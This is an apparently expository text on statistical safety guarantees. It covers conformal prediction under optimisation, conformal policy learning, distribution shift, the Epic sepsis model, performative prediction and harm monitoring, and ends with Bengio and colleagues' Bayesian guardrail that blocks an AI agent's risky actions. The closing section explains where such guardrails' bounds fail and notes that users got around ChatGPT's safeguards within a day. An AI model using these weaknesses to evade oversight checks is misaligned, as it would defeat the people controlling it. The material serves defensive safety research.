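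Staying close to the existing rule is one way to keep the weights small. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) describes a method that mixes a new rule with the existing one in steps of a tenth, tests each mixture on held-out records and returns the one with the best bound. Because this compares eleven candidates, a strict guarantee would need to correct for the number of comparisons. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) instead uses a model to reduce the variance. In a simulated driving task, this led to much larger improvements than weighting alone, which could not be used to approve rules that differed greatly from the existing one.

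Repeated use of such an algorithm weakens the guarantee. The original paper stated that the probability of ever accepting a bad rule over k rounds was at most 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to kδ. For ten rounds with δ = 0.05, the limit is therefore 50%, not 10%, although the true probability may be lower.

### What conformal prediction promises

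The bounds so far concern a rule's average risk. *Conformal prediction* instead puts a limit on the outcome of a single case. Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts the peak concentration of a drug in a patient's blood. In split conformal prediction, it takes these steps:

1. It sets aside 99 patients whose data it did not use to train the model.
2. For each of them, it calculates the actual concentration minus the prediction.
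3. It sorts these 99 errors and takes the 90th smallest as its margin.
4. For a new patient, it adds the margin to the prediction and uses the sum as an upper limit.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It is among the lowest 90 with probability 90%, so the limit holds with the same probability. In general, for m patients and an allowed failure rate α, the hospital takes the k-th smallest error, where k is (1 − α)(m + 1) rounded up. This works for any model, and a bad model only makes the margin larger.

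This interval coverage is an average over random patients and random sets of 99. Coverage varies from set to set around 90%, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. It can also differ between groups. If 80% of patients are in group A and the rest are in group B, a margin that is sufficient for everyone in A but only half of B still has 90% coverage overall.

### When an optimiser picks the case

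Now suppose the hospital uses the model to choose doses, and gives each patient the highest dose for which the prediction plus the margin is within the safe limit. The doses are no longer random, and this rule again favours those for which the model's prediction is too low. The prediction plus the margin is also often right at the limit, so any underestimate larger than the margin takes the patient over it.

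Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, prove that coverage for random cases then gives no protection in general. We can describe their example as a choice of doses u and v of two drugs, each between 0 and 1. A combination is safe if u + v is at most 1. The model leaves out the first drug and predicts a total of v, so its error is u.

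For random combinations, u is uniformly distributed, so a 90% margin is about 0.9. This margin has the correct coverage, since v + 0.9 is at least u + v in 90% of random combinations. With it, the hospital accepts any combination where v + 0.9 ≤ 1, which means v ≤ 0.1.

Suppose the optimiser chooses as much of the second drug as possible, and either as much or as little of the first as possible, depending on the patient's needs. It then always chooses v = 0.1, with u = 1 for patients who need the first drug and u = 0 for the rest. When u = 1, the total is 1.1, which is unsafe. The share of chosen combinations that are unsafe therefore equals the share of patients who need the first drug, p, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Raising the coverage to 99% doesn't help, because the optimiser then chooses v = 0.01 and the total when u = 1 is still above 1.

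Thind and colleagues show that a model that ignores one of two drugs, though poor, need not be too optimistic on average. The same is true of the best straight-line fit that uses only v, which is too high as often as it is too low.

Reweighting the calibration data, the usual remedy for distribution shift, cannot make the random combinations represent the chosen ones. Every chosen combination lies exactly on the line v = 0.1, and a random combination has zero probability of landing on it.

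Thind and colleagues found the same problem in simulations of a chemical reactor, a chemical plant and a water network. In each, a learned model replaced a safety or production requirement. Without a margin, the optimiser's decisions broke the requirement in 49%, 37% and 51% of tasks, respectively. With a conformal margin of about 90% coverage, they broke it in 49%, 35% and 49%. In six of 15 runs, the margin slightly increased the number of violations.

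In a further experiment on the first two systems, the margin covered between 89.5% and 99% of random inputs in all 30 runs. It covered less than 90% of the optimiser's decisions in 26 runs, and only 17% in the worst. Random points equally close to the boundary had much better coverage in almost every run, so the low coverage came from the optimiser's choice of points, not just from the model being weak near the boundary. When the researchers added a strong penalty that pulled the optimiser towards a safe point, coverage of its decisions was 100% in 28 runs.

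### Calibrating on the decisions themselves

As a remedy, Thind and colleagues propose testing the margin on the decisions that the optimiser returns. This follows the same principle as calibrating a verifier on the answers it selects. The user draws random tasks, such as sets of prices, and divides them into separate groups. The user uses the first two groups to adjust several candidate margins to the same cost and pick the one with the fewest violations. The user then fixes that margin, runs the optimiser on 300 new tasks, and checks each decision against the true requirement.

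The number of violations gives an exact upper bound on the violation rate. The main study set the highest acceptable rate at 12% and tested 40 margins, so each test was allowed an error probability of 0.05/40. A margin passed if it led to at most 19 violations in 300 tasks, or 6.3%. With probability at least 95%, no margin that passes has a true violation rate above 12%.

The researchers checked 30 of the 40 margins on 200 further tasks each. Violation rates were at most 5% for the 22 margins that had passed, well below the 12% limit, and between 13% and 20% for the eight that had failed. The method therefore separated the good margins from the bad ones.

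The researchers also designed a correction that widens the margin where the optimiser's decisions had shown large errors. They compared it with seven alternatives at equal cost, and it had no more violations than the alternative in 57 of 62 comparisons. They left out the certification step, so this result applies only to the correction. At the lowest cost level, the corrected decisions still broke the requirement in 42% of reactor tasks and 35% of water network tasks, so these margins would have failed certification.

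The main limitation is that someone must be able to check the decisions. Choosing and certifying one margin took 1,800 runs of the simulator. A hospital without a reliable simulator would have to give patients the chosen doses and measure the results, in a trial like the one for "B only". The certificate also applies only to the same optimiser and mix of tasks. A different optimiser could find different weaknesses in the same model.

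### From prediction sets to actions

Conformal prediction can also produce a set of possible answers, such as diagnoses, that contains the correct one with probability 1 − α. The set doesn't determine what to do. A 2025 paper by Kiyani and colleagues proposed choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss within the set. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, object that this ignores disasters outside it. They show that the largest possible expected loss of an action is

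L_in + α × max(0, L_out − L_in),

where L_in and L_out are its worst losses inside and outside the set. An adversary who wanted to make the expected loss as large as possible would put probability 1 − α on the worst answer inside the set and α on the worst one outside.

For example, suppose a patient with chest pain has a 95% prediction set that contains only heartburn and muscle strain. Sending the patient home has a loss of at most 1 for either condition but 100 for a heart attack, so its worst expected loss is 1 + 0.05 × 99 = 5.95. Keeping the patient in hospital has a loss of 4 for conditions in the set and 10 for those outside it, so its worst expected loss is 4 + 0.05 × 6 = 4.3. The new formula therefore favours keeping the patient in hospital, whereas a rule that considered only the conditions in the set would send the patient home.

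An optimiser's search is less of a problem here, because choosing an action does not change the diagnosis. But the formula assumes that the set is right 95% of the time for every kind of patient, and conformal prediction generally ensures this only on average across patients. If sets for patients with chest pain are right only 80% of the time, the worst expected loss of sending them home is 20.8. Wang and Dobriban report fewer critical mistakes in experiments with ordinary prediction sets, but their proof of optimality doesn't apply to those sets.

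### Limiting the share of people made worse off

Jin and Egami's conformal policy learning limits the probability that a rule treats someone who would have done better untreated. Nobody can observe this harm directly, so the method flags treated people with a bad outcome and untreated people with a good one. Anyone whom treatment would make worse off has a bad outcome with it and a good one without it, so the method flags them whether or not they were treated. It also flags many people whom treatment would not harm, which makes it cautious.

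The method trains a model on separate data to rank people by how suitable they seem for treatment. In the simplest case, a trial that treats half the participants at random, it calculates for each new person

p = (1 + flagged cases ranked at least as suitable) / (1 + all calibration cases),

and treats the person if p is at most the chosen limit α. With 999 calibration cases and a limit of 2.5%, it treats a new person if at most 24 flagged cases rank as high or higher. A poor ranking model makes the rule less useful but does not invalidate the limit.

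To avoid unnecessary flags, the method calibrates on treated people where bad outcomes with treatment are predicted to be rare, and on untreated people where good outcomes without treatment are predicted to be rare. This corresponds to using the smaller of the two upper bounds on the share of people made worse off. If the model's predictions converge on the truth, the rule's average outcome approaches the best achievable by any rule guaranteed to respect the harm limit.

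The guarantee requires a yes-or-no outcome, known treatment probabilities, and new people from the same population as the trial. One person's treatment must also not affect another's outcome. With observational data, the guarantee holds only approximately, and only in large samples. As with the doubly robust estimate, no unrecorded factor can affect both treatment and outcome, and at least one of the two models must be right. When both models were wrong in a simulation designed to make the method fail, the rate moderately exceeded the limit.

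Jin and Egami applied the method to a trial in which people talked with ChatGPT about a conspiracy theory they believed. An outcome counted as good if the person's belief score after the conversation was below 50 out of 100. The table gives results, with a limit of 2.5%, for 667 people whose data the researchers had held back.

| Rule | People treated | Estimated upper limit on share made worse off | Good outcomes |
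|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everybody | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| Conformal policy learning | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |

The method kept most of the benefit. But the 2.5% estimate has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, so these data alone can't confirm that the rule stays within the limit, and the assurance that it does comes mainly from the proof.

The limit is a share of all people, not of those treated. If a rule treats only 10% of people, a limit of 2.5% allows a quarter of those treated to be made worse off. The limit also doesn't ensure that fewer people are harmed overall. With a limit of 10%, the method would usually let the clinic treat group B, because the clinic's model wrongly predicts a benefit and treatment would make at most 6% of all patients worse off. The rate of harm would rise from 8% to 10% even though the guarantee held.

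### What a certificate must state

A certificate must state which cases it covers, since a limit that holds for random patients may not hold for patients or doses that an optimiser picked. It must also state the exact rule, including any optimiser and margin, and how many candidates were tested, including those that failed. Finally, it must state what the probability is taken over, because this differs between the methods.

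| Method | What has a limit | The probability is taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding bound, Learn then Test | The risk of every certified rule | Samples of test data |
| Split conformal prediction | The chance that an outcome exceeds its upper limit | Calibration samples and a random new case |
| Selected-risk calibration | The violation rate of the optimiser's decisions | Samples of test tasks |
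| Conformal policy learning | The chance that treatment makes a person worse off | Samples of records and a random new person |

The guarantees that average over new cases are weaker for someone who will use one rule for years. For example, a 2.5% limit in conformal policy learning would allow half of all samples to produce rules that make 4% of people worse off, if the other half produced rules that make 1% worse off. Learn then Test instead restricts how often a rule that exceeds the limit passes.

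A 95% confidence guarantee describes the algorithm that produces the rules, as Thomas et al. (2019) explain for their own framework. It doesn't mean that a certified rule has a 95% probability of being safe. If a clinic tested only unsafe rules, it would approve at most 5% of them, but every rule it approved would be unsafe.

If a treatment had passed the staged trial with 25 harms among 200 patients, the clinic could certify with 95% confidence that at most 17% of such patients come to harm with it. The clinic should also state that the patients were consecutive arrivals in group B and that it tested no other treatment. It should give the date of the trial, because the result may not hold once conditions change.

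## When conditions change after the rule is chosen

A trial shows how a rule worked for the patients and doctors of one period. The mix of cases can change afterwards, for example if a clinic starts to attract older patients. The risk of harm in a given kind of case can also change, so that the same kind of patient fares better or worse than before with the same treatment. The rule itself can also change what people do or record.

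These changes look different in the data. A change of mix shows up in the recorded characteristics of new patients, before anybody knows their outcomes, while the rate of harm within each group and treatment stays the same. A change in the link appears only in the outcomes, as a new rate of harm among patients with the same recorded characteristics. Effects of the rule begin when a hospital adopts it, so if ten hospitals adopt it in different months, the effects begin in different months. A new strain of a disease would spread regardless of those dates.

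*Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (Blanchet, Si and colleagues, 2020) calls a change of mix "covariate shift" and a change in the link "concept drift", and attributes concept drift to characteristics that nobody recorded. In the earlier frailty example, treatment harmed half of the frail patients in group B and a tenth of the others, or 30% of the group. If the frail share fell from 50% to 20%, treatment would harm 18%. If untreated patients still had a 20% risk, the clinic should then treat the group. However, its records would show no change of mix because they omit frailty.

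Some changes in the link don't affect the choice. If a new strain adds five percentage points to the risk of harm both with and without treatment, the better option stays the same. Adjaho and Christensen (2022) prove more generally in *Externally Valid Policy Choice* that the best rule for an experimental population remains best under a certain class of changes in outcomes, if patients' characteristics stay the same.

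### When a change of mix reverses the choice

Suppose treatment lowers the probability of harm from 0.10 to 0.06 in group C and raises it from 0.10 to 0.20 in group D.

| Rule | Risk if D is 20% of cases | Risk if D is 40% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Treat everyone | 0.088 | 0.116 |
| Treat C only | 0.068 | 0.076 |

A hospital that can treat the groups differently should treat only group C, whatever the mix of groups. The risk of this rule rises from 0.068 to 0.076, so an old certificate could be out of date even though the rule is still the right choice. A hospital that must treat everyone alike should switch from treating everyone to treating nobody once group D exceeds two sevenths (about 29%) of cases.

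Blanchet and colleagues explain that this can happen whenever a decision-maker limits the form of the rule, for instance to a small decision tree that people can understand. Even an unrestricted rule can fail if the records contained too few cases from a group that later grows.

An analyst can calculate in advance how much a population's makeup would have to change to overturn a finding. *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts* (2021) develops such a measure for policy experiments, including one on health insurance in Oregon. Comparing average characteristics isn't enough to tell whether a finding will hold in a new population. If a drug helps 50-year-olds but harms people aged 20 and 80, it will have opposite results in a population of 50-year-olds and one split evenly between 20 and 80, even though their average age is the same.

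### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that doctors need to treat early. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model from the software company Epic that updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system, 7% of which involved sepsis. With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Among the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time.

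The *area under the curve* (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The Michigan researchers measured an AUC of 0.63. The developer had claimed 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Changed conditions may not explain all of this gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes later research in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and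 more patients with several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across published validations.

The first version used fixed coefficients. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic released a second version in November 2022, which it trains on local records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, immediately after each introduced it. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. Local training may explain some of the improvement, but the second version is also a different type of model.

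The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases still differed between sites. It was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or send far too many alerts. Even at these local thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

Alerts may also have affected the data in this study. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if, among other things, a doctor had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, which makes the patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis and the alert more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, which makes a large new effect less likely. But the first version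 had already been sending alerts, so the historical rates could be distorted in the same way. The study did not measure whether the alerts reduced deaths.

### Stable rules and best rules

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions *performative* when acting on them changes what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using the model. Its *performative risk* is

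PR(θ) = average loss of model θ over cases drawn from D(θ).

The *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. A model is *performatively stable* if, on the data that its own use creates, no other model has a lower loss. Retraining it on that data therefore gives the same model.

A rule can be stable, meaning that retraining on the data it produces leads to the same rule, and still be worse than another rule. Suppose that hospitals X and Y each harm 12% of patients in an operation they rarely perform, and that regular practice lowers this to 8% at X and 6% at Y. If a rule sends almost everyone to X, the records will show 8% at X and 12% at Y, so each retraining will choose X again. Sending almost everyone to Y would be safer, but the records contain no evidence of this. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as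 one whose optimality nobody can refute from the data it produces.

An example from Perdomo and colleagues shows that the best model for prediction can also be unstable. Half the cases have a feature x = 1 and half have x = −1. The model predicts a probability of harm of 0.5 + θx, and using it makes the actual probability 0.5 + (0.2 + 0.2θ)x. Starting from θ = 0, repeated retraining gives θ = 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching 0.25. At θ = 0.25, the model predicts 0.75 for cases with x = 1, and 75% of them come to harm.

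However, the average squared error is lowest at θ = 0.33, where the model predicts 0.83 for these cases and 77% come to harm. The predictions are miscalibrated, but they make the outcomes more certain and so easier to predict. Half of all cases end in harm whatever θ is. A decision-maker who wants less harm must therefore use harm, not prediction error, as the loss.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

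ε < γ/β,

where ε limits how far the data shift when the parameters change, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast its slope changes. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

Decisions based on thresholds often violate this condition. Suppose a hospital prevents all harm when the predicted probability of harm is at least 0.5 and does nothing otherwise. If the model predicts 1, nobody comes to harm, so the retrained model predicts 0. The hospital then stops intervening, everyone comes to harm, and the next model predicts 1 again. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common when people act on thresholds.

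Under further conditions, the stable and optimal models lie within a distance proportional to ε of each other. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that developers often aim for stability as a substitute for optimality because stability is easier to reach. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which retraining converges to the only stable model, which has the highest performative risk of any model.

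### A harmful rule that still looks accurate

The radiotherapy example from van Amsterdam and colleagues shows how this can hurt patients. Suppose the hospital used to treat everyone, and has 500 patients with slow-growing tumours and 500 with fast-growing ones. Of the patients with slow-growing tumours, 60% survive six months with or without therapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive six months with therapy and 20% without. The new rule withholds therapy from patients with fast-growing tumours because their predicted survival is lower.

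| | Everyone treated | Therapy withheld for fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 300 | 300 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 200 | 100 |
| Deaths | 500 | 600 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

With a single yes-or-no feature, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of deaths that were among patients with fast-growing ones. Both shares rise under the new rule, even though 100 more patients die.

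A calibration check would find a problem here, because the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of these patients now survive. But if the hospital responds by retraining the model, the new one will predict 20%, pass the calibration check, and still rank these patients last, so the harmful rule will stay in place.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a rise in AUC means for hospitals that previously treated either everybody or nobody.

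| New rule | Earlier practice | A rise in AUC indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Treat patients at high risk | Nobody treated | Harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | Everyone treated | Benefit |
| Treat patients at low risk | Nobody treated | Benefit |
| Treat patients at low risk | Everyone treated | Harm |

A fall in AUC indicates the opposite. These results assume a single yes-or-no feature and an unchanged mix of patients, so hospitals can't use them to diagnose most real models. But they show that a hospital can't judge a rule by its AUC alone. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, harmful rules sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

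Effective treatment can also make a good model look worse than it is. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated a model that led doctors to treat an additional 16% of patients. The model's true accuracy hadn't changed, but the share of harm cases it appeared to catch was about 40% too low, and the share of its alerts that appeared correct was about 65% too low.

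Ansari and colleagues correct for this by estimating how many patients would have come to harm without the model. Suppose that 20% of patients trigger an alert and 10% of those come to harm. If the additional treatments prevented harm in 4% of all patients, the alerts would have been correct for 30% of flagged patients (0.10 + 0.04/0.20) without those treatments. The correction requires a reliable estimate of the treatments' effect and assumes that the model influences doctors only through alerts.

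### Reweighting and planning for the worst case

If only the mix changes, an analyst can weight each old record by its group's new share divided by its old share. When group D grows from 20% to 40% of cases, its records get a weight of 2 and those of group C a weight of 0.75. The estimated risk of treating everyone is then 0.116, the correct value for the new mix. With 1,000 records, the effective sample size falls only to 800, but it would fall to about 61 if group D had grown from 1% instead of 20%. Reweighting does not correct for a change in the link, and the new data must include the same characteristics as the old.

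*Distributionally robust policy learning* prepares for changes that nobody has observed yet. Blanchet and colleagues consider every distribution whose KL divergence from the old one is at most δ, and choose the rule with the best worst-case result. For a yes-or-no harm event and a rule with true risk r, the worst-case risk is the largest q for which

q log(q/r) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − r)) ≤ δ.

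This q increases with r, so for yes-or-no harms the rule with the lowest risk also has the lowest worst-case risk. The method raises the reported risk but doesn't change which rule is chosen. Increasing group D from 20% to 40% of cases gives a divergence of about 0.105. With that as the limit, the worst-case risk is 24% for treating everyone and 26% for treating nobody, so the method still selects treating everyone, although treating nobody is better when group D makes up 40% of cases.

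The limit is too broad here because it also allows harm to become more common in either group. If the analyst considers only changes in the mix of groups, with group D making up at most 40%, the highest risk of harm is 11.6% for treating everyone and 10% for treating nobody. The cautious choice is then to treat nobody, which raises the risk of harm by 1.2 percentage points if the mix stays the same.

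*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2023) sets separate limits on how much the cases and the costs can change. *Invariant Policy Learning* (2021) explores judging each rule by its worst result across a set of environments, such as different hospitals. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) looks for the rule with the largest worst-case advantage instead of the best worst-case result.

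The hardest part is deciding how large a change, δ, to allow for. Blanchet and colleagues estimate δ from differences between places where data exist, such as cities in a Michigan voting study. They also suggest setting a limit on how much performance to give up if nothing changes, and choosing the largest δ within that limit. Either way, the guarantee no longer holds if the actual change exceeds δ. More data make it easier to find the robust rule, but we can't use them to determine how different the future will be.

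### Monitoring harm and deciding when to revert

*From Algorithm to Bedside* states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, although changes in laboratory equipment, coding practice or patients can make them worse. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a study in which only about 9% of healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had plans for monitoring after deployment.

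A clinic should monitor the inputs, the treatments given and the rate of harm, preferably by group. A change in the mix of patients can be seen earliest in the inputs. A change in the rate of harm takes longer to detect, especially if it is small. If a clinic expects an 8% rate of harm and tests once at the 5% significance level, it needs about 470 patients for a 90% chance of detecting a rise to 12%, but about 6,600 for a rise to 9%. With twelve independent tests a year, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%.

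A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart allows continuous monitoring. To watch for a rise in the harm rate from 8% to 12%, the clinic adds log(0.12/0.08) = 0.41 to a running total for each harmed patient and subtracts log(0.92/0.88) = 0.044 for each unharmed patient. The clinic never lets the total fall below zero, and it raises an alarm when the total reaches 4. At a steady 8%, a false alarm would occur about once in 7,000 patients. After a rise to 12%, the alarm would come after about 340 patients on average, and about 14 more of them would have been harmed than at the old rate. After a rise to 9%, the alarm would take about 2,000 patients.

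Neither test shows why harm has increased. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that other changes can distort any comparison of the periods before and after a rule is introduced. They recommend randomly giving some doctors access to the model and comparing their patients with those of the other doctors. This takes more patients than randomising patients individually, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. If each doctor has 50 patients and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.02, the trial needs 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98 times as many patients.

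The clinic could also keep randomising a small share of patients to the old rule. With 10% on the old rule, it would need about 4,600 patients in total for a 90% chance of detecting the difference if the harm rate is 12% under the new rule and 8% under the old one. An even split would need only 1,900. But if the new rule is actually two percentage points safer, an even split would lead to ten more harms per 1,000 patients than using the new rule for everyone, compared with two more for the 10% share. Ansari and colleagues consider it ethically difficult to withhold a model from some patients once it has become part of standard care.

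Before introducing the new rule, the clinic should decide what would trigger a return to the old one, and it should keep the staff and supplies needed to switch back. An alarm from the CUSUM chart could justify pausing the new rule at once, while data from the randomised patients help to establish the cause. If harm has risen just as much among patients on the old rule, switching back won't help, and the clinic will have to collect new records and choose a rule again.

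## Bounding the probability of harm from an AI agent's actions

A clinic that monitors its rule can stop using it after some patients are harmed. That may be too late for an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as email or a command line, because a single wrong action could delete a company's database. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) therefore propose checking each action before the agent takes it. A *guardrail*, separate from the agent, estimates an upper bound on the probability that the action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the bound is above a set limit.

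### Guaranteed safe AI

The proposal belongs to a wider programme. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that the most dangerous AI systems should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and that testing alone can't show that they do. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Even a long record of safe use supports only a limited conclusion. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once per million miles. By the 3/n rule, we can be 95% confident only that it fails less than three times per million miles, and this bound no longer holds if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars.

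A *guaranteed safe* system needs three components: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model. The strongest guarantee would be a mathematical proof. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimated upper bound on the probability of harm, if the estimate converges as the available computing power grows.

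Bengio and colleagues work on a verifier for this weaker kind of guarantee. Their world model is a set of theories, each with a probability learned from data, and their specification defines harm as an event that either happens or doesn't.

### The cautious theory

The guardrail works in four steps.

1. It starts with a set of theories. Each theory assigns probabilities to everything the guardrail might observe, and to harm after any action.
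2. It gives each theory a prior probability and multiplies this by the probability that the theory assigned to the data so far. Rescaled to add up to 1, the results are the theories' *posterior* probabilities.
3. For the proposed action, it works out the probability of harm under each theory.
4. It finds the theory with the largest product of posterior and probability of harm. This is the *cautious theory*, and the guardrail compares its probability of harm with the limit.

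Bengio and colleagues explain the idea with a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the majority may overrule the expert who is right. Always following the most pessimistic expert would be safe, but one very implausible opinion could block every action. Multiplying each theory's estimate of harm by the theory's posterior probability gives implausible theories less influence.

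Here are two cases with the same three theories.

| Theory | Probability of harm | Posterior, case 1 | Product, case 1 | Posterior, case 2 | Product, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.006 | 0.70 | 0.007 |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.29 | 0.0145 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

In case 1, the products add up to 0.071, which is the average probability of harm. The third theory has the largest product, so the cautious estimate is 0.5. With a limit of 0.1, a guardrail using the average would allow the action, but one using the cautious theory would block it.

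In case 2, the second theory has the largest product and the cautious estimate is only 0.05, so the guardrail would allow the action. But if the third theory is true, the action has a 50% chance of causing harm.

The cautious estimate can even be lower than the average. Suppose one theory has a posterior of 0.5 and predicts harm with probability 0.1, while ten similar theories have posteriors of 0.05 each and predict harm with probability 0.9. Multiplying posterior by harm probability gives 0.05 for the first theory and 0.045 for each of the others, so the cautious estimate is the first theory's 0.1, although the average is 0.5. The result depends on whether we count the ten similar theories separately or as one.

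### When the bound holds

The first guarantee assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The set of theories can be infinite but must be countable. It must include the true theory, which must have a prior above zero, and no two theories may assign the same probabilities to all observations. Under these conditions, with probability 1, the cautious estimate is never below the true probability of harm from some point on.

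To see why, write w for a theory's posterior and h for its probability of harm. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior, so w(true) ≥ w(cautious). The cautious theory has the largest product by definition. Hence

w(true) × h(cautious) ≥ w(cautious) × h(cautious) ≥ w(true) × h(true),

and dividing by w(true) gives h(cautious) ≥ h(true).

Nobody can tell when this point has come without knowing which theory is true. The guarantee also applies only once the true theory has the highest posterior, when a guardrail could get the exact probability of harm by using the most probable theory. Caution is most useful before then, as in case 1 if the third theory is true, but the theorem does not cover that period.

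The number of observations needed depends on how much the theories' predictions about them differ. In case 2, the first theory is 70 times as probable as the third. If the third is true and each observation reduces the natural logarithm of that ratio by 0.01 on average, it takes about 425 observations to make the two equally probable. If their predictions differ only for an action that nobody has taken, no amount of data on other actions will change the ratio. The theorem avoids this data coverage problem by assuming that the theories make different predictions about the observations.

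An agent's observations are rarely independent, because each action affects what it sees next. The second guarantee therefore drops that assumption, and it no longer requires the theories to differ. It relies on the fact that the true theory's posterior is unlikely to fall very far. For any δ, the probability that it ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. This leads directly to a bound that holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ:

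h(true) ≤ (largest product w × h) / (δ × prior of the true theory).

The bound is often useless. In case 1, with equal priors of 1/3 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.05/(0.05 × 1/3) = 3, which adds no information because a probability can't exceed 1.

A better method ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory only if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all theories ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm among the theories it kept, much as pessimistic selection can judge a rule by the worst of several plausible models. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate never falls below the true probability of harm.

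In case 2, the third theory's share is 0.01. For 95% confidence with equal priors, α must be below 0.0167. With α just below that limit, the guardrail discards the third theory and estimates 0.05. For 98% confidence, α must be below 0.0067, so the guardrail keeps the third theory and estimates 0.5.

This guarantee covers every action the agent might propose, because it depends only on whether the true theory is still in the set. Conformal margins, by contrast, can fail when an optimiser picks the case. However, α must shrink as the number of theories grows. With a million equally likely theories, 95% confidence requires an α below one in 20 million, so even an extremely improbable theory can block an action.

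### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails in a simulated game, a version of the bandit problem. In each episode, an agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times. Each action has ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see, and a hidden list determines which features count. The reward is the number of the action's features that count, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit "explodes" and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the mean reward of the best action in an average episode, so the actions with the highest rewards also tend to be the most dangerous.

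Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists corresponds to a theory, and all the theories have the same prior. The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, with several limits on the probability of harm.

| Guardrail | Estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Probability under the true theory | Almost no explosions with a low limit, but many with a limit of 0.1 |
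| Averaging | Average over all theories | No explosions with a low limit, frequent ones with a higher limit |
| Cautious theory | Probability under the theory with the largest product | Few explosions, but little reward |
| Highest in the set | Highest probability among the theories kept | Like the cautious theory for α near 0; frequent explosions for α near 1 |

Even the cheating guardrail failed with a limit of 0.1, because the limit applied to each action separately. If each of 25 actions had a 10% probability of causing an explosion, 93% of episodes would end in one. To keep the risk for a whole episode at 5%, the limit for each action would have to be about 0.2%.

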